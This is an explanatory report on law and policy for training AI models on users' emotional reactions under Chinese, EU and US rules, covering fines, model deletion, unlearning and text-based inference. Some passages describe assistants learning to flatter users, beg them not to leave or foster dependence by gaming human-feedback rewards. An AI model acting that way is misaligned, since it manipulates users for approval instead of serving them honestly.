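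The measures don't define sensitive personal information. China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, defines it as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include biometric, health and financial account information, and anything about a child under 14, but not emotions. Dong and Wang consider a person's mental condition usually sensitive. That would include a record that someone seemed suicidal, but a record that someone disliked an answer is much less likely to qualify.

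Other provisions limit what a provider can train a model to do. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Developers use rewards to specify precisely what they want from a model, so a regulator could treat a reward as evidence of such a goal. For example, a provider would find it difficult to defend a reward for keeping lonely users talking.

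Article 8 prohibits excessive catering to users, but translations differ on whether a regulator must also show that the service induced dependence and undermined real relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the three elements with "or", so excessive catering alone might be enough. Latham & Watkins join them with "and". In the Chinese phrase that Han Kun uses, damage to relationships reads more naturally as the result of the catering and dependence, which favours the narrower interpretation that all three are required.

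China also regulates some AI development before release, which the EU AI Act mostly does not. Separate ethics rules from 2026 require expert review of research on systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. Han Kun expects these rules to cover companion robots. It is less clear whether they would cover an ordinary assistant tested on paid raters, as in Case C.

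The fines in the measures are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. If another law sets a penalty for the violation, that penalty applies instead. For a large company, the greater threat is an order to stop the service. Around the time the rules took effect, the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua reports the suspensions alongside the rules but doesn't say the rules caused them.

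### Keeping safety and training apart

A provider can comply with both the duty to detect distress and the limit on training, but only if it divides its data early.

One workable design runs a distress detector on each message as it arrives. The result goes to the part of the system that chooses a safe response and, in an emergency, alerts a contact. The provider stores the result under restricted access and never gives it to the training team as a score or reward. Before each training run, a filter removes sensitive conversations unless the user has separately consented. Users can delete their chat records, so the provider would be wise to check for deletions then too.

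The filter has to identify sensitive conversations, and the distress detector is the obvious tool for finding many of them. Using its results to leave a conversation out is much easier to justify than using them to improve the model, but it means the two systems can't be completely separate.

The filter will also make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 2,000 involve serious distress, and the filter catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would remove 1,600 distressed conversations and 9,980 ordinary ones, and leave 400 distressed conversations in the training data. A more sensitive setting might catch 95% and wrongly flag 5%. That would leave only 100 distressed conversations but remove 49,900 ordinary ones. Article 16 has no exception for sensitive data left in by accident, so the provider has a reason to accept that loss.

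For emotion-based training, the 5% is a disproportionately large loss. The ordinary conversations that a distress detector flags by mistake are likely to be ones where people are upset or angry, and these contain some of the strongest reactions to the model's answers. Without them, the data would over-represent calm users.

Without users' consent, a provider also loses its best evidence about emergencies. If its detector misses a veiled remark about suicide, the provider can't use that conversation to train the next version. Asking for consent during a crisis would be inappropriate, and the answer would mean little. Asking at registration is better, though the people who agree may not be those most at risk.

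Providers have partial substitutes for training on users' messages. Clinicians could write realistic conversations, or a language model could simulate them, as in Tencent's RLVER project. The measures allow synthetic training data if the provider assesses its safety. Because Article 16 restricts only training, a provider might also test a new detector on real cases, although general privacy law would still apply. With any of these substitutes, the provider would learn less about how its own users express distress than it would by training on their messages.

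Providers can't give interaction data to a third party without explicit consent or a legal basis, even if the data aren't sensitive. A small company whose AI companion runs on another developer's model therefore couldn't simply send that developer its users' reactions. Dong and Wang add that the measures don't make clear whether that developer also counts as a provider.

Dong and Wang's own proposals would leave providers holding more emotional data. The measures give special protection to children and older people, but not to people with mental illness. Dong and Wang suggest identifying people with mental illness by assessing users before they can open highly immersive features, and reassessing them if their behaviour changes. They would forbid companies to use the results for commercial profiling, price discrimination or anything else unrelated to risk. This ban would be stricter than the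 current rules because it would apply even with consent.

### Cases A and D in China

The man in Case A wants help with his tax return. That is question answering, so the measures probably don't apply, even though a recogniser is scoring his face. The result under Hong's test is less certain. Emotion recognition is on, but its results affect only the next version of the model, and Hong proposed the test to decide when a dialogue becomes emotional.

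The classification could change with use. If the man began returning every evening to talk about his divorce, and the assistant remembered the details and consoled him, their conversations would look like sustained emotional interaction. The provider would then have to watch for signs of distress and get separate consent before training on anything sensitive.

His face may count as sensitive information in either situation, because the privacy law lists biometric information as sensitive. The developer could argue that it never uses his expression to identify him, much as companies argue in Illinois. But his tax conversation may include bank details, which are sensitive whether or not his face is, so getting his separate consent is safer for the developer.

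In Case D, whether the woman types or speaks doesn't affect whether the measures apply, though it does matter under the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition. Her complaint about a third wrong answer probably still falls outside the measures, because she too is asking for information. Even if she sent it to a companion, the complaint would not express an extreme emotion or be obviously sensitive, so the provider could train on it without the separate consent that Article 16 requires, as long as it followed the ordinary privacy rules. The December draft would have required separate consent.

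If she later told the companion that she wanted to die, the provider would have to respond and contact someone. It would also have to keep that message out of training unless she had separately agreed. Both messages could come from the same conversation, so a provider that stores only one permission for the whole chat can't handle them correctly.

### UNESCO, Chile and Vietnam

In paragraph 17 of its 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, UNESCO asks governments to apply the same ethical principles to brain data and to non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, according to *Governing Mental-State Inference*. Those principles could cover a frown, a tone of voice or a typed complaint, as well as the brain signals in the robot-arm experiment.

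The recommendation also warns against pressuring people to agree by making access to goods or services depend on giving up such data, and against sharing the data without a proper legal basis or an explicit opt-in. A developer who offered video calls only to people who let it train on their faces would go against the spirit of that advice. But the recommendation isn't binding, so no regulator could fine the developer for this. It proposes rules that become stricter as risks rise, but leaves governments to decide which systems to cover and what their providers must do.

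Chile's constitution requires legislation on the use of science and technology in people to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. This clearly covers electrical signals from a headset. It probably doesn't cover a frown, because if it protected everything that originates in the brain, it would cover almost everything people do, including typing. This narrower reading would leave most emotion-based training to Chile's other laws.

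Vietnam's AI law prohibits using AI to exploit vulnerable people's weaknesses in ways that cause harm. Dong and Wang note that the law counts people without legal capacity as vulnerable. A company could violate the prohibition by detecting a user's distress, by any method, and using it to sell them something harmful.

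## What can happen to a model trained on unlawfully taken emotional data?

Deleting unlawful recordings doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. If the developer can keep the model, it may treat a fine as the price of the data and go on selling the assistant that the data improved. If a regulator can make the developer destroy or retrain the model, the developer has much less reason to break the law. European data protection authorities have this power but don't have to use it. The EU AI Act provides larger fines, but it is doubtful that its other penalties apply to a model trained with an unlawful emotion recogniser.

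### Fines under the AI Act

The maximum fine for breaking the emotion recognition ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the duties on high-risk systems, or for failing to tell people that a recogniser is running, is €15 million or 3%, according to the amended Article 99, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million in Case B, where the assistant reads an employer's staff, and up to €60 million for breaching the high-risk duties in Case A.

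For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €280,000 for breaking the ban.

These fines have been available since 2 August 2025, according to Bauer Group's *Sanctions Regime*, but regulators can't fine anyone for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties begin in December 2027. When regulators set a fine, they consider the financial benefit the company gained, among other factors, so they could increase the fine, up to the maximum, if unlawful training made the assistant more valuable.

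### Taking a system off the market

National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can restrict or prohibit the system if the company doesn't act, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to the restriction. The deadline is 30 days for breaches of the AI Act's bans, according to DATUREX's reprint of the article.

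If a developer built its assistant on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office enforces the Act instead. Under the European Union's July amendment, the Office can inspect premises, question staff and order a company to keep documents. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions. For the developer with a turnover of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day. In Case B, the insurer would still answer to a national authority, because it is a separate company that only uses the assistant.

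EU product law allows authorities to order the destruction of a product, and the AI Office shares that power. It is hard to decide which system to withdraw, because the ban covers the recogniser, while the assistant trained on its scores might not infer emotions. A regulator could argue that the assistant is part of the same unlawful operation, but the Act doesn't explicitly extend the ban to models trained with a banned system. The developer would answer that the breach ended when it switched off the recogniser.

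A settlement could avoid this dispute. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The developer might promise to delete the reward model and retrain the assistant, even if the Office is unsure whether it could order this.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised anyone under the emotion recognition ban. The case Euronews reported in mid-October, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), was not about emotion recognition. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying. Anyone can complain to a regulator, but a claims handler who sees a webcam cannot tell that software on a server elsewhere is scoring the recordings. Some countries also set up their authorities late.

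### What data protection authorities can do to the model

Under the GDPR, authorities can act against the trained model as well as the company's use of the data. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists measures they can impose after unlawful training, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and deletion of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial deletion isn't possible, an authority may order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model or both.

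Any such order must be proportionate. Authorities can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting an assistant with millions of users over a few hundred unlawful recordings would be hard to justify if the developer could retrain it without them.

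This power is especially important in Case B, where the AI Act doesn't clearly prohibit the assistant itself. Training that breaks the Act's ban probably has no legal basis under the GDPR either, so a data protection authority might still be able to order the assistant's deletion.

The EDPB also considers whether a company can keep using a model after unlawful training, and describes three scenarios.

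In the first, the model still contains the personal data and the same company uses it. An order to delete the data would also prevent the company from processing it through the model. Without such an order, authorities decide case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the assistant, the unlawful training counts against it when an authority balances those interests against people's rights.

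In the second scenario, another company uses the model, which still contains the data. That company must make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The greater the risk, the more thorough the check should be. Germany's federal data protection authority likewise leaves open the possibility that an unlawfully developed model can be used lawfully, according to the law firm Heuking (2026).

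In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the EDPB considers that the earlier breach shouldn't affect that operation. If the company then processes new users' data, that processing needs its own legal basis, but the earlier breach doesn't make it unlawful.

The third scenario could help developers who use emotion-based training. If the developer in Case A removed answers that repeated the man's salary or other details, it might be impossible to recover anything about him from the assistant, even though his reactions helped train it.

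But a large language model may contain other people's personal data, for example from web pages used in its initial training. The scenarios don't clearly cover a model that contains such data but no trace of the unlawful recordings. The developer could argue that only the unlawfully used data matter. An authority could reply that the model as a whole isn't anonymous, and that the developer can't prove anonymity just by claiming it.

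The digital rights group EDRi warns in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025) that ambiguities in the opinion may let companies evade the rules. One ambiguity concerns anonymous models. Authorities can still impose measures for the unlawful training, and their general powers include ordering a model's deletion. But the opinion doesn't explain when deleting a model that contains no personal data would be proportionate.

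National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules. This could support an argument against further training on the recordings, but whether running a finished model counts as using them is a separate question.

### American orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy improperly trained models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms developed with it, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The agency first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

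The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos and videos, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, so adding lawful data to the training set would not have exempted a model.

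In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on children's data from its weight-loss app Kurbo. The FTC alleged that the company had collected the data without proper parental consent.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. In 2023, the company agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

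The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes between harm done while creating a model and harm done by using it, and concludes that destroying the model is often inappropriate. The Everalbum and Kurbo cases mainly involved improper collection, while the Rite Aid case mainly involved how the company used its system. Unlawful emotion-based training is more like Everalbum and Kurbo, because the developer harms people when it takes their reactions, even if the assistant it trains works well.

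None of these companies had used emotional reactions as training rewards. Everalbum, Weight Watchers and Rite Aid also settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, didn't contest its case. The orders therefore don't show that a court would let the FTC impose the same remedy on a company that contested it.

The agency has since become less likely to use the remedy. In December 2025, it cancelled a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation, according to Alston & Bird. That order didn't require Rytr to destroy a model, but cancelling it shows that the agency's priorities have changed.

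A 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match is more relevant because it concerns their handling of users' data. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that the settlement forbids them to misrepresent their data practices but doesn't require them to delete anything. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The FTC appears not to have issued any new orders in 2026 to destroy an AI model trained on improperly obtained data. For now, damages in Illinois are probably a greater threat to a developer who scans users' faces without a release.

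### Removing what a model has learned

The most reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters saved earlier in training. If the developer saved one just before the emotion-based training began, it can restore that checkpoint and repeat the later training without the emotional rewards. This usually takes much less computing time than training a large language model from the beginning, but it may still delay a release.

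Training data collected later also need checking. If the developer collected ordinary ratings after the emotion-based training, people were rating answers from the altered assistant, so the unlawful data influenced which answers they saw. Reusing those ratings could bring back some of the unlawful data's effect.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model without repeating all the training. Exact unlearning produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained by the same method on the same dataset with that data left out.

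One way to make a person's data easier to remove is to divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. Then only the model that used that person's data needs retraining. This could work for a small recogniser or reward model, but it is much harder for a large assistant whose parameters were all trained on the same data.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to avoid the answers that the emotional rewards had encouraged. But the model may learn to suppress a behaviour rather than lose it. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly removed information from language models with a small amount of further training.

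The effects of emotional rewards are also harder to unlearn than facts. If a model has memorised a telephone number, the developer can test whether it still produces the number. But a tendency to be warmer or briefer has many possible causes, and some of it may come from lawful training. To find out how warm the assistant would have been without the unlawful data, the developer would ideally train another version without that data, and could then release that version instead of trying to make the original unlearn the data's effects.

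### A second model that never used the recordings

Suppose the developer in Case A unlawfully scores the reactions of 50,000 consumers and trains a reward model to predict those scores from the text of an answer. People often smile when an answer begins by praising their question, so the reward model gives 0.6 to an answer with praise and 0.4 to the same answer without it.

Before the emotion-based training, the assistant chooses each version half the time. As usual, the developer combines the reward with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty and training finds the best balance between the two, then:

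new odds of praise = old odds × e^((0.6 − 0.4)/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds that the assistant praises the question rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it does so 88% of the time instead of 50%. The developer then trains a cheaper second model to imitate the assistant's answers. This model learns to praise questions just as often, although it has never used the recordings, the scores or the reward model.

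If the second model would otherwise have praised half the questions too, the effect of each additional deletion is:

| What the developer removes | Praise by the assistant | Praise by the second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recordings and scores | 88% | 88% |
| The reward model as well | 88% | 88% |
| The assistant's emotion-based training as well | 50% | 88% |
| The assistant's old answers from the second model's training as well | 50% | 50% |

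A consumer's right to have their data deleted protects their privacy, but a single request would barely change the assistant. If the reward gap were simply the difference between the average scores of two groups of 25,000 people, removing one person would change the assistant's 88% by less than 0.01 percentage points. Only an order covering the whole group would change the assistant noticeably.

An American order worded like Everalbum's would probably cover the assistant, because the developer made it partly with biometric information. It's less clear that the order would cover the second model, which learned only from the assistant's answers. A European regulator might also struggle to justify an order against the second model, which might contain no personal data from the recordings and doesn't infer emotions. An order would be even harder to justify if another company had bought the answers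 and trained the second model itself.

A regulator couldn't find out where the praise came from by testing the second model, because ordinary ratings can also teach a model to flatter people. The regulator would need records of which reactions trained each version of the reward model, which assistant that version trained, and which later models learned from the assistant's answers. The developer would need the same records to show that a particular model was unaffected.

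A careful developer would also keep the emotional reward separate from rewards for accuracy and safety, and save a checkpoint before training with the emotional reward. It could then set that reward's weight to zero and repeat only the affected training. A developer that combined all the rewards into one score and kept no record of where each came from might have to discard lawful training to be sure of removing the unlawful part.

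## Should the law also cover emotions read from typed words?

The law should probably cover some emotions read from typed words, particularly at work and in schools, but a rule as strict as the one for cameras would also cover ordinary customer complaints. Under the EU AI Act, the software in Case A, which scores the man's face as he frowns at an answer, is high-risk, and the developer must tell him it is running. But the Act's rules on emotion recognition appear not to apply when the woman in Case D types that she is fed up.

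### The gap

CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says the Commission's exclusion covers systems that infer emotions from written text without using biometric data. This is broader than the Commission's example about the tone of an article, but it is a fair summary because the guidelines elsewhere exclude from the ban all emotion inference that doesn't use biometric data.

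The distinction depends on the input, even if the developer learns the same thing from the woman's words as from her keystrokes. A developer could probably take Case A outside the rules by transcribing what the man says, deleting the video and sound, and scoring only the transcript.

Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* describes two versions of a case in which an employer receives a score classifying a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software computes the score from brain signals in one version and from the applicant's writing and old online posts in the other. Different laws may apply to the two versions, even though the score, its accuracy and the hiring decision are the same.

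Scientific doubts about emotion recognition don't justify treating text differently. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personalities from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with the people's own reports at an average of 0.29, about the same as the 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between the strength of an emotion and its facial expression. The study tested personality rather than emotion, and newer models may do better, but the result gives no reason to assume that inferences from text need fewer safeguards.

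A better justification is that people have more control over their words. The woman can reread her message before sending it, while the man may not know that he is frowning. This is convincing for what she says outright, but much less so if software infers from months of her messages that she is depressed, because she never chose to reveal that.

### Will developers switch to text?

Developers have an incentive to switch from Case A to Case D. From December 2027, Case A will require a conformity assessment, and in Illinois it may already require a written release. Case D requires neither, so a developer who can get a similar training signal from typed words would save money and avoid legal risk.

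But there is little evidence that the law is causing such a shift. WildReward shows that developers can build a reward model from users' messages, and Meta has trained chatbots on heart emojis, but Meta's stated reasons for choosing hearts would be good ones even if cameras were unregulated. The high-risk duties also haven't started, so it is early to look for an effect on consumer products. Better evidence would be a company that used cameras in Texas and only text in Europe, or one that dropped its camera signal shortly before the European duties began.

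Text may also be a poor replacement when people don't state their feelings. In *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tried to predict how speakers would feel later in a conversation, which could help a customer-service agent or tutoring system react early. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings, their best unaided network scored 0.14 for the next prediction, while repeating the rating of the speaker's previous emotional state scored 0.625.

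That simple rule had the advantage of using a human rating of the earlier emotion. When the researchers replaced that rating with a software estimate, the rule's score fell to 0.07. The study used small networks added to existing language and speech models, so the results don't show the limits of the best current systems. But they suggest that a developer can't assume a transcript contains everything a camera would have captured.

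If developers did move from reading faces to using explicit complaints, users might benefit. A complaint such as "This is the third wrong answer" is less intrusive to collect than a video, and it shows the developer what to fix. A move to engagement signals, such as how long people keep talking, would be more worrying. These signals can reward an assistant for making itself hard to leave, and they needn't involve biometric data or an emotion label.

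Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design predictably follows from business models that depend on engagement. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech platforms* makes a similar argument about chatbots that use emotional tricks to keep people talking. A law that discouraged the use of cameras but left engagement rewards alone could therefore improve privacy and still make assistants more manipulative.

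### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Two of the AI Act's bans apply whether or not a developer uses biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting certain vulnerabilities.

The manipulation ban applies only if four conditions are met. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Finally, the resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

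The ban can cover manipulation that no one intended. The European Commission warns that a system can learn manipulative techniques by "gaming" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is similar to emotion-based training. For example, if users respond warmly when an assistant begs them not to leave, training could teach it to beg without any engineer asking for this. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm.

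Two of the Commission's examples show that whether the ban applies depends heavily on the harm. The ban could cover a companion app that uses emotional cues that make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It couldn't cover a companion app that uses emotion technology to be more appealing and keep users more engaged, but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An app that keeps training on its users' reactions could begin like the second and gradually become like the first.

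The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. A company that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support is acting lawfully, but one that secretly infers when a customer is most likely to accept a higher price is manipulating that customer. Even then, the ban requires significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires a material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Debt or temporary unemployment may count as a specific situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting a lonely person might still breach Article 5(1)(a). A regulator concerned about companion apps would therefore often have to prove a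 breach of Article 5(1)(a), which is more demanding.

Harm is difficult to prove because training can slightly change the behaviour of a very large number of people. Suppose a new reward raises the share of users who become seriously dependent on an assistant from 1% to 1.2%. Among a million users, that is 2,000 additional people, but nobody could identify them among the 12,000 dependent users. A fair test would randomly assign people to the old or new version. It would need about 43,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and usually only the developer could run it.

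The Commission says a plausible causal link and a reasonable likelihood of harm are enough, so a regulator doesn't have to identify those 2,000 people. But it also says the Act's bans should be interpreted narrowly, because violations carry the highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. The European Policy Centre argues that existing enforcement is too complicated and slow to stop the harm.

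Neither Case A nor Case D appears to breach these bans. An assistant isn't manipulating anyone when it learns from a frown or a complaint how to explain tax more clearly. The bans concern what the assistant does to people, so they give the woman no right to know that software is scoring her messages.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law is easier to apply in one respect, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's transactional decision, such as whether to buy something. This test suits a chatbot that waits until a user is miserable to sell her a subscription much better than it suits one that damages her friendships.

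The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace this directive. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Article 10 of the proposal would ban all traders from designing or operating an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already bans such designs in the EU, but only on online platforms. A chat window seems to be an online interface, and "operating" it could include generating the replies, but this argument is untested. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

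The proposal's concept of vulnerability is also broader than that in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. It would cover any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could include a bereavement or, perhaps, severe loneliness.

The proposal's article on advertising would ban adverts targeted through profiling if the trader uses special category data or knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article doesn't. A company that timed an advert to the woman's frustration might therefore not breach that article, because frustration isn't normally special category data, though the general ban on manipulation might still apply.

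EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had gone further, calling for a legal presumption that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling. This would make cases easier to prove, because a regulator wouldn't first have to show that the design had manipulated people.

*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that some of the proposal's restrictions would protect only minors. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) identifies significant advances in the proposal, including rules on addictive design, but leaves open whether it would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents.

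### How far should the law go?

Proposals for reform differ mainly in what brings a system under the rules. They would have these effects on the two consumer cases:

| Proposed rule | Case A: face and voice | Case D: typed words |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total ban on inferring emotions | Forbidden | Forbidden if the ban includes text |
| Duties for any inference about a mental state | Allowed with stricter safeguards | Allowed with basic safeguards |
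| Special rules for bodily signals | Covered | Not covered |
| Special rules for neural signals | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reliance on consent | Allowed if the man agrees | Allowed if the woman agrees |

In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the use of AI to infer people's emotions highly undesirable. They wanted to prohibit it except for certain health and research purposes. Their wording wasn't limited to faces and voices, but the draft Act's definition of emotion recognition was, so it is unclear whether they meant to include text.

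A ban would spare regulators from having to prove harm or measure accuracy. It would also address two dangers that Horiuchi describes. A wrong inference can lead an institution to treat someone badly, while a correct one can expose a secret or reveal a weakness to exploit. More accurate recognisers reduce the first danger but may increase the second.

However, a ban that included text would forbid too much. Companion chatbots in California and China must respond to signs of suicidal distress, and they can hardly do this without analysing what people write. Lawmakers could add an exception for safety, but the ban would still affect harmless practices. In Case D, the developer could comply by replacing the label "frustrated" with "the user says the answer is wrong". The new label would be more accurate because it records what she said, but the training would hardly change.

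Horiuchi proposes a different approach that builds on the UNESCO recommendation. Duties would begin when technology produces a score, label or other representation that someone treats as evidence of a person's mental state and that can be linked to that person. They would apply even if the developer called the score "engagement", as long as the developer used it as evidence of what the person felt. They would not apply to personalisation based only on people's expressed choices or observed conduct.

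How strict the duties are then depends on seven questions, including whether the inference is hidden, whether it affects a major decision such as hiring, and whether refusing would seriously disadvantage the person. The answers place a permitted practice in one of three tiers. Other practices, such as secretly inferring someone's religion to exclude them from a job, fall into a separate category and are presumptively prohibited.

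Case A would probably fall into the second tier because the camera monitors the man throughout the conversation. The developer would have to test whether the scores are valid for their stated use and whether they work equally well for different groups. It would also have to get and renew the man's explicit permission and give him a way to pause the system.

Case D would probably fall into the first tier. The developer would have to explain what the label means and how uncertain it is, use it only for the stated purpose, and let the woman delete it. She could also stop the labelling without losing access to the assistant. If the developer recorded only that she had reported a wrong answer, it might have none of these duties, because it would be using what she expressed.

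This treats the two cases more sensibly than the AI Act does, but the boundaries would be hard to apply. "Continuous monitoring" could cover both a camera and a classifier that reads every message, which would put Case D in the second tier too. Horiuchi accepts that the thresholds are provisional and untested.

Lawmakers could instead regulate only harmful uses, such as manipulation or unfair hiring, without creating a category for mental-state inferences. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative to the proposal. The weakness of this alternative is that a company may store an emotion score for months and pass it to others before anyone uses it harmfully. In Europe, the GDPR already restricts such storage and sharing, since a label such as "frustrated" is personal data. Horiuchi's proposal would therefore probably add more protection in countries with weaker privacy laws.

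Rules tied to the body or brain are easier to apply, because a company knows whether it has attached a sensor or switched on a camera. Another reason for such rules is that some devices are invasive or can act directly on the person. But a rule for neural data alone, like California's, would not cover the man's frown, and any rule based on bodily signals would not cover an employer who inferred instability from an applicant's old posts. Horiuchi would keep extra duties for invasive devices but still give people some protection when no such device is used.

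Some developers and emotion researchers would rather rely on consent. An autistic person may want software that interprets other people's expressions, and a user may be happy to help improve an assistant. A ban overrides both choices. The European Commission gives consent some weight when it distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. In one of its examples, a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is transparent and users freely agree.

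Consent works reasonably well for deciding whose reactions a developer may collect, but it doesn't control what the developer does to everyone else. If the man in Case A refuses, he may still receive an assistant trained on the reactions of people who agreed, along with any flattery it learned from them. Repeated requests could also make consent meaningless. Ströbele Romero warns that one of the rules in the Digital Fairness Act could become the new cookie banner, and the same could easily happen to requests to analyse emotions.

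The case for covering text is strongest at work and in schools, where people can't freely refuse. If the insurer in Case B turned off its webcams and let the developer label its staff's messages as frustrated, the imbalance of power would be the same. Extending the EU ban to these messages would bring it closer to California's AB 1883. Employees could still report a wrong answer, and the developer could train on the report without inferring how they felt. For consumers, a duty to explain the labelling and let people switch it off would be more proportionate than a ban.

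### Does regulation make the science look better than it is?

The AI Act expresses serious doubts about whether machines can infer emotions, yet it defines "emotion recognition systems" and lists emotions they might detect. Critics can reasonably object that this vocabulary suggests the technology works. Horiuchi discusses the same danger for laws about mental states generally, where institutions may treat an uncertain score as a fact about someone's mind once the law has named it.

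*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) makes a related argument about the words people use for AI agents. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, the company described it as "confused". The paper argues that such language directs attention towards managing a troubled person and away from technical controls. It uses the case as an illustration and doesn't claim that different words would have changed Microsoft's decisions. The term "emotion recognition" could mislead in a similar way, because "recognition" implies that the emotion is there for the software to find.

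The Act's definition partly answers the objection, because it covers systems "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions, whether or not they succeed. Banning such systems also doesn't endorse them. The objection is stronger against the high-risk rules, because a recogniser that passes a conformity assessment will look officially approved, even if the provider tested it only against observers' labels.

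Horiuchi would address this by calling the output an "attribution" and stating that legal coverage doesn't make an attribution valid or admissible as evidence. A company would also have to record how it obtained the score, including the task, the setting and whether the person cooperated. In Case A, that record might show the man was reading a difficult tax form when he frowned, which would help an engineer decide whether to treat the frown as displeasure.

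## Does training on emotional reactions make an AI better or only more pleasing?

Training on emotional reactions can make an AI better or only more pleasing, depending on why users react as they do. Rewarding smiles makes an assistant more useful if users smile because an answer solved their problem, but teaches it to flatter if they smile because the answer praised them. No published trial appears to have trained a commercial assistant on its users' faces or voices, so the evidence comes from related signals such as thumbs-up ratings, emojis and simulated emotions.

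### What reactions can add

Most users give no deliberate feedback, but a camera could be used to score every reply without any effort from them. Reactions can also show where an answer went wrong. The man in Case A might give the whole tax explanation a thumbs-up because he eventually understood it, but his frown shows that the second step was hard. Someone too embarrassed to admit confusion, or too upset to rate anything, may still sound confused or upset.

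Paid raters' judgements can't fully replace this information. The raters usually follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these judgements may not match what everyday users care about.

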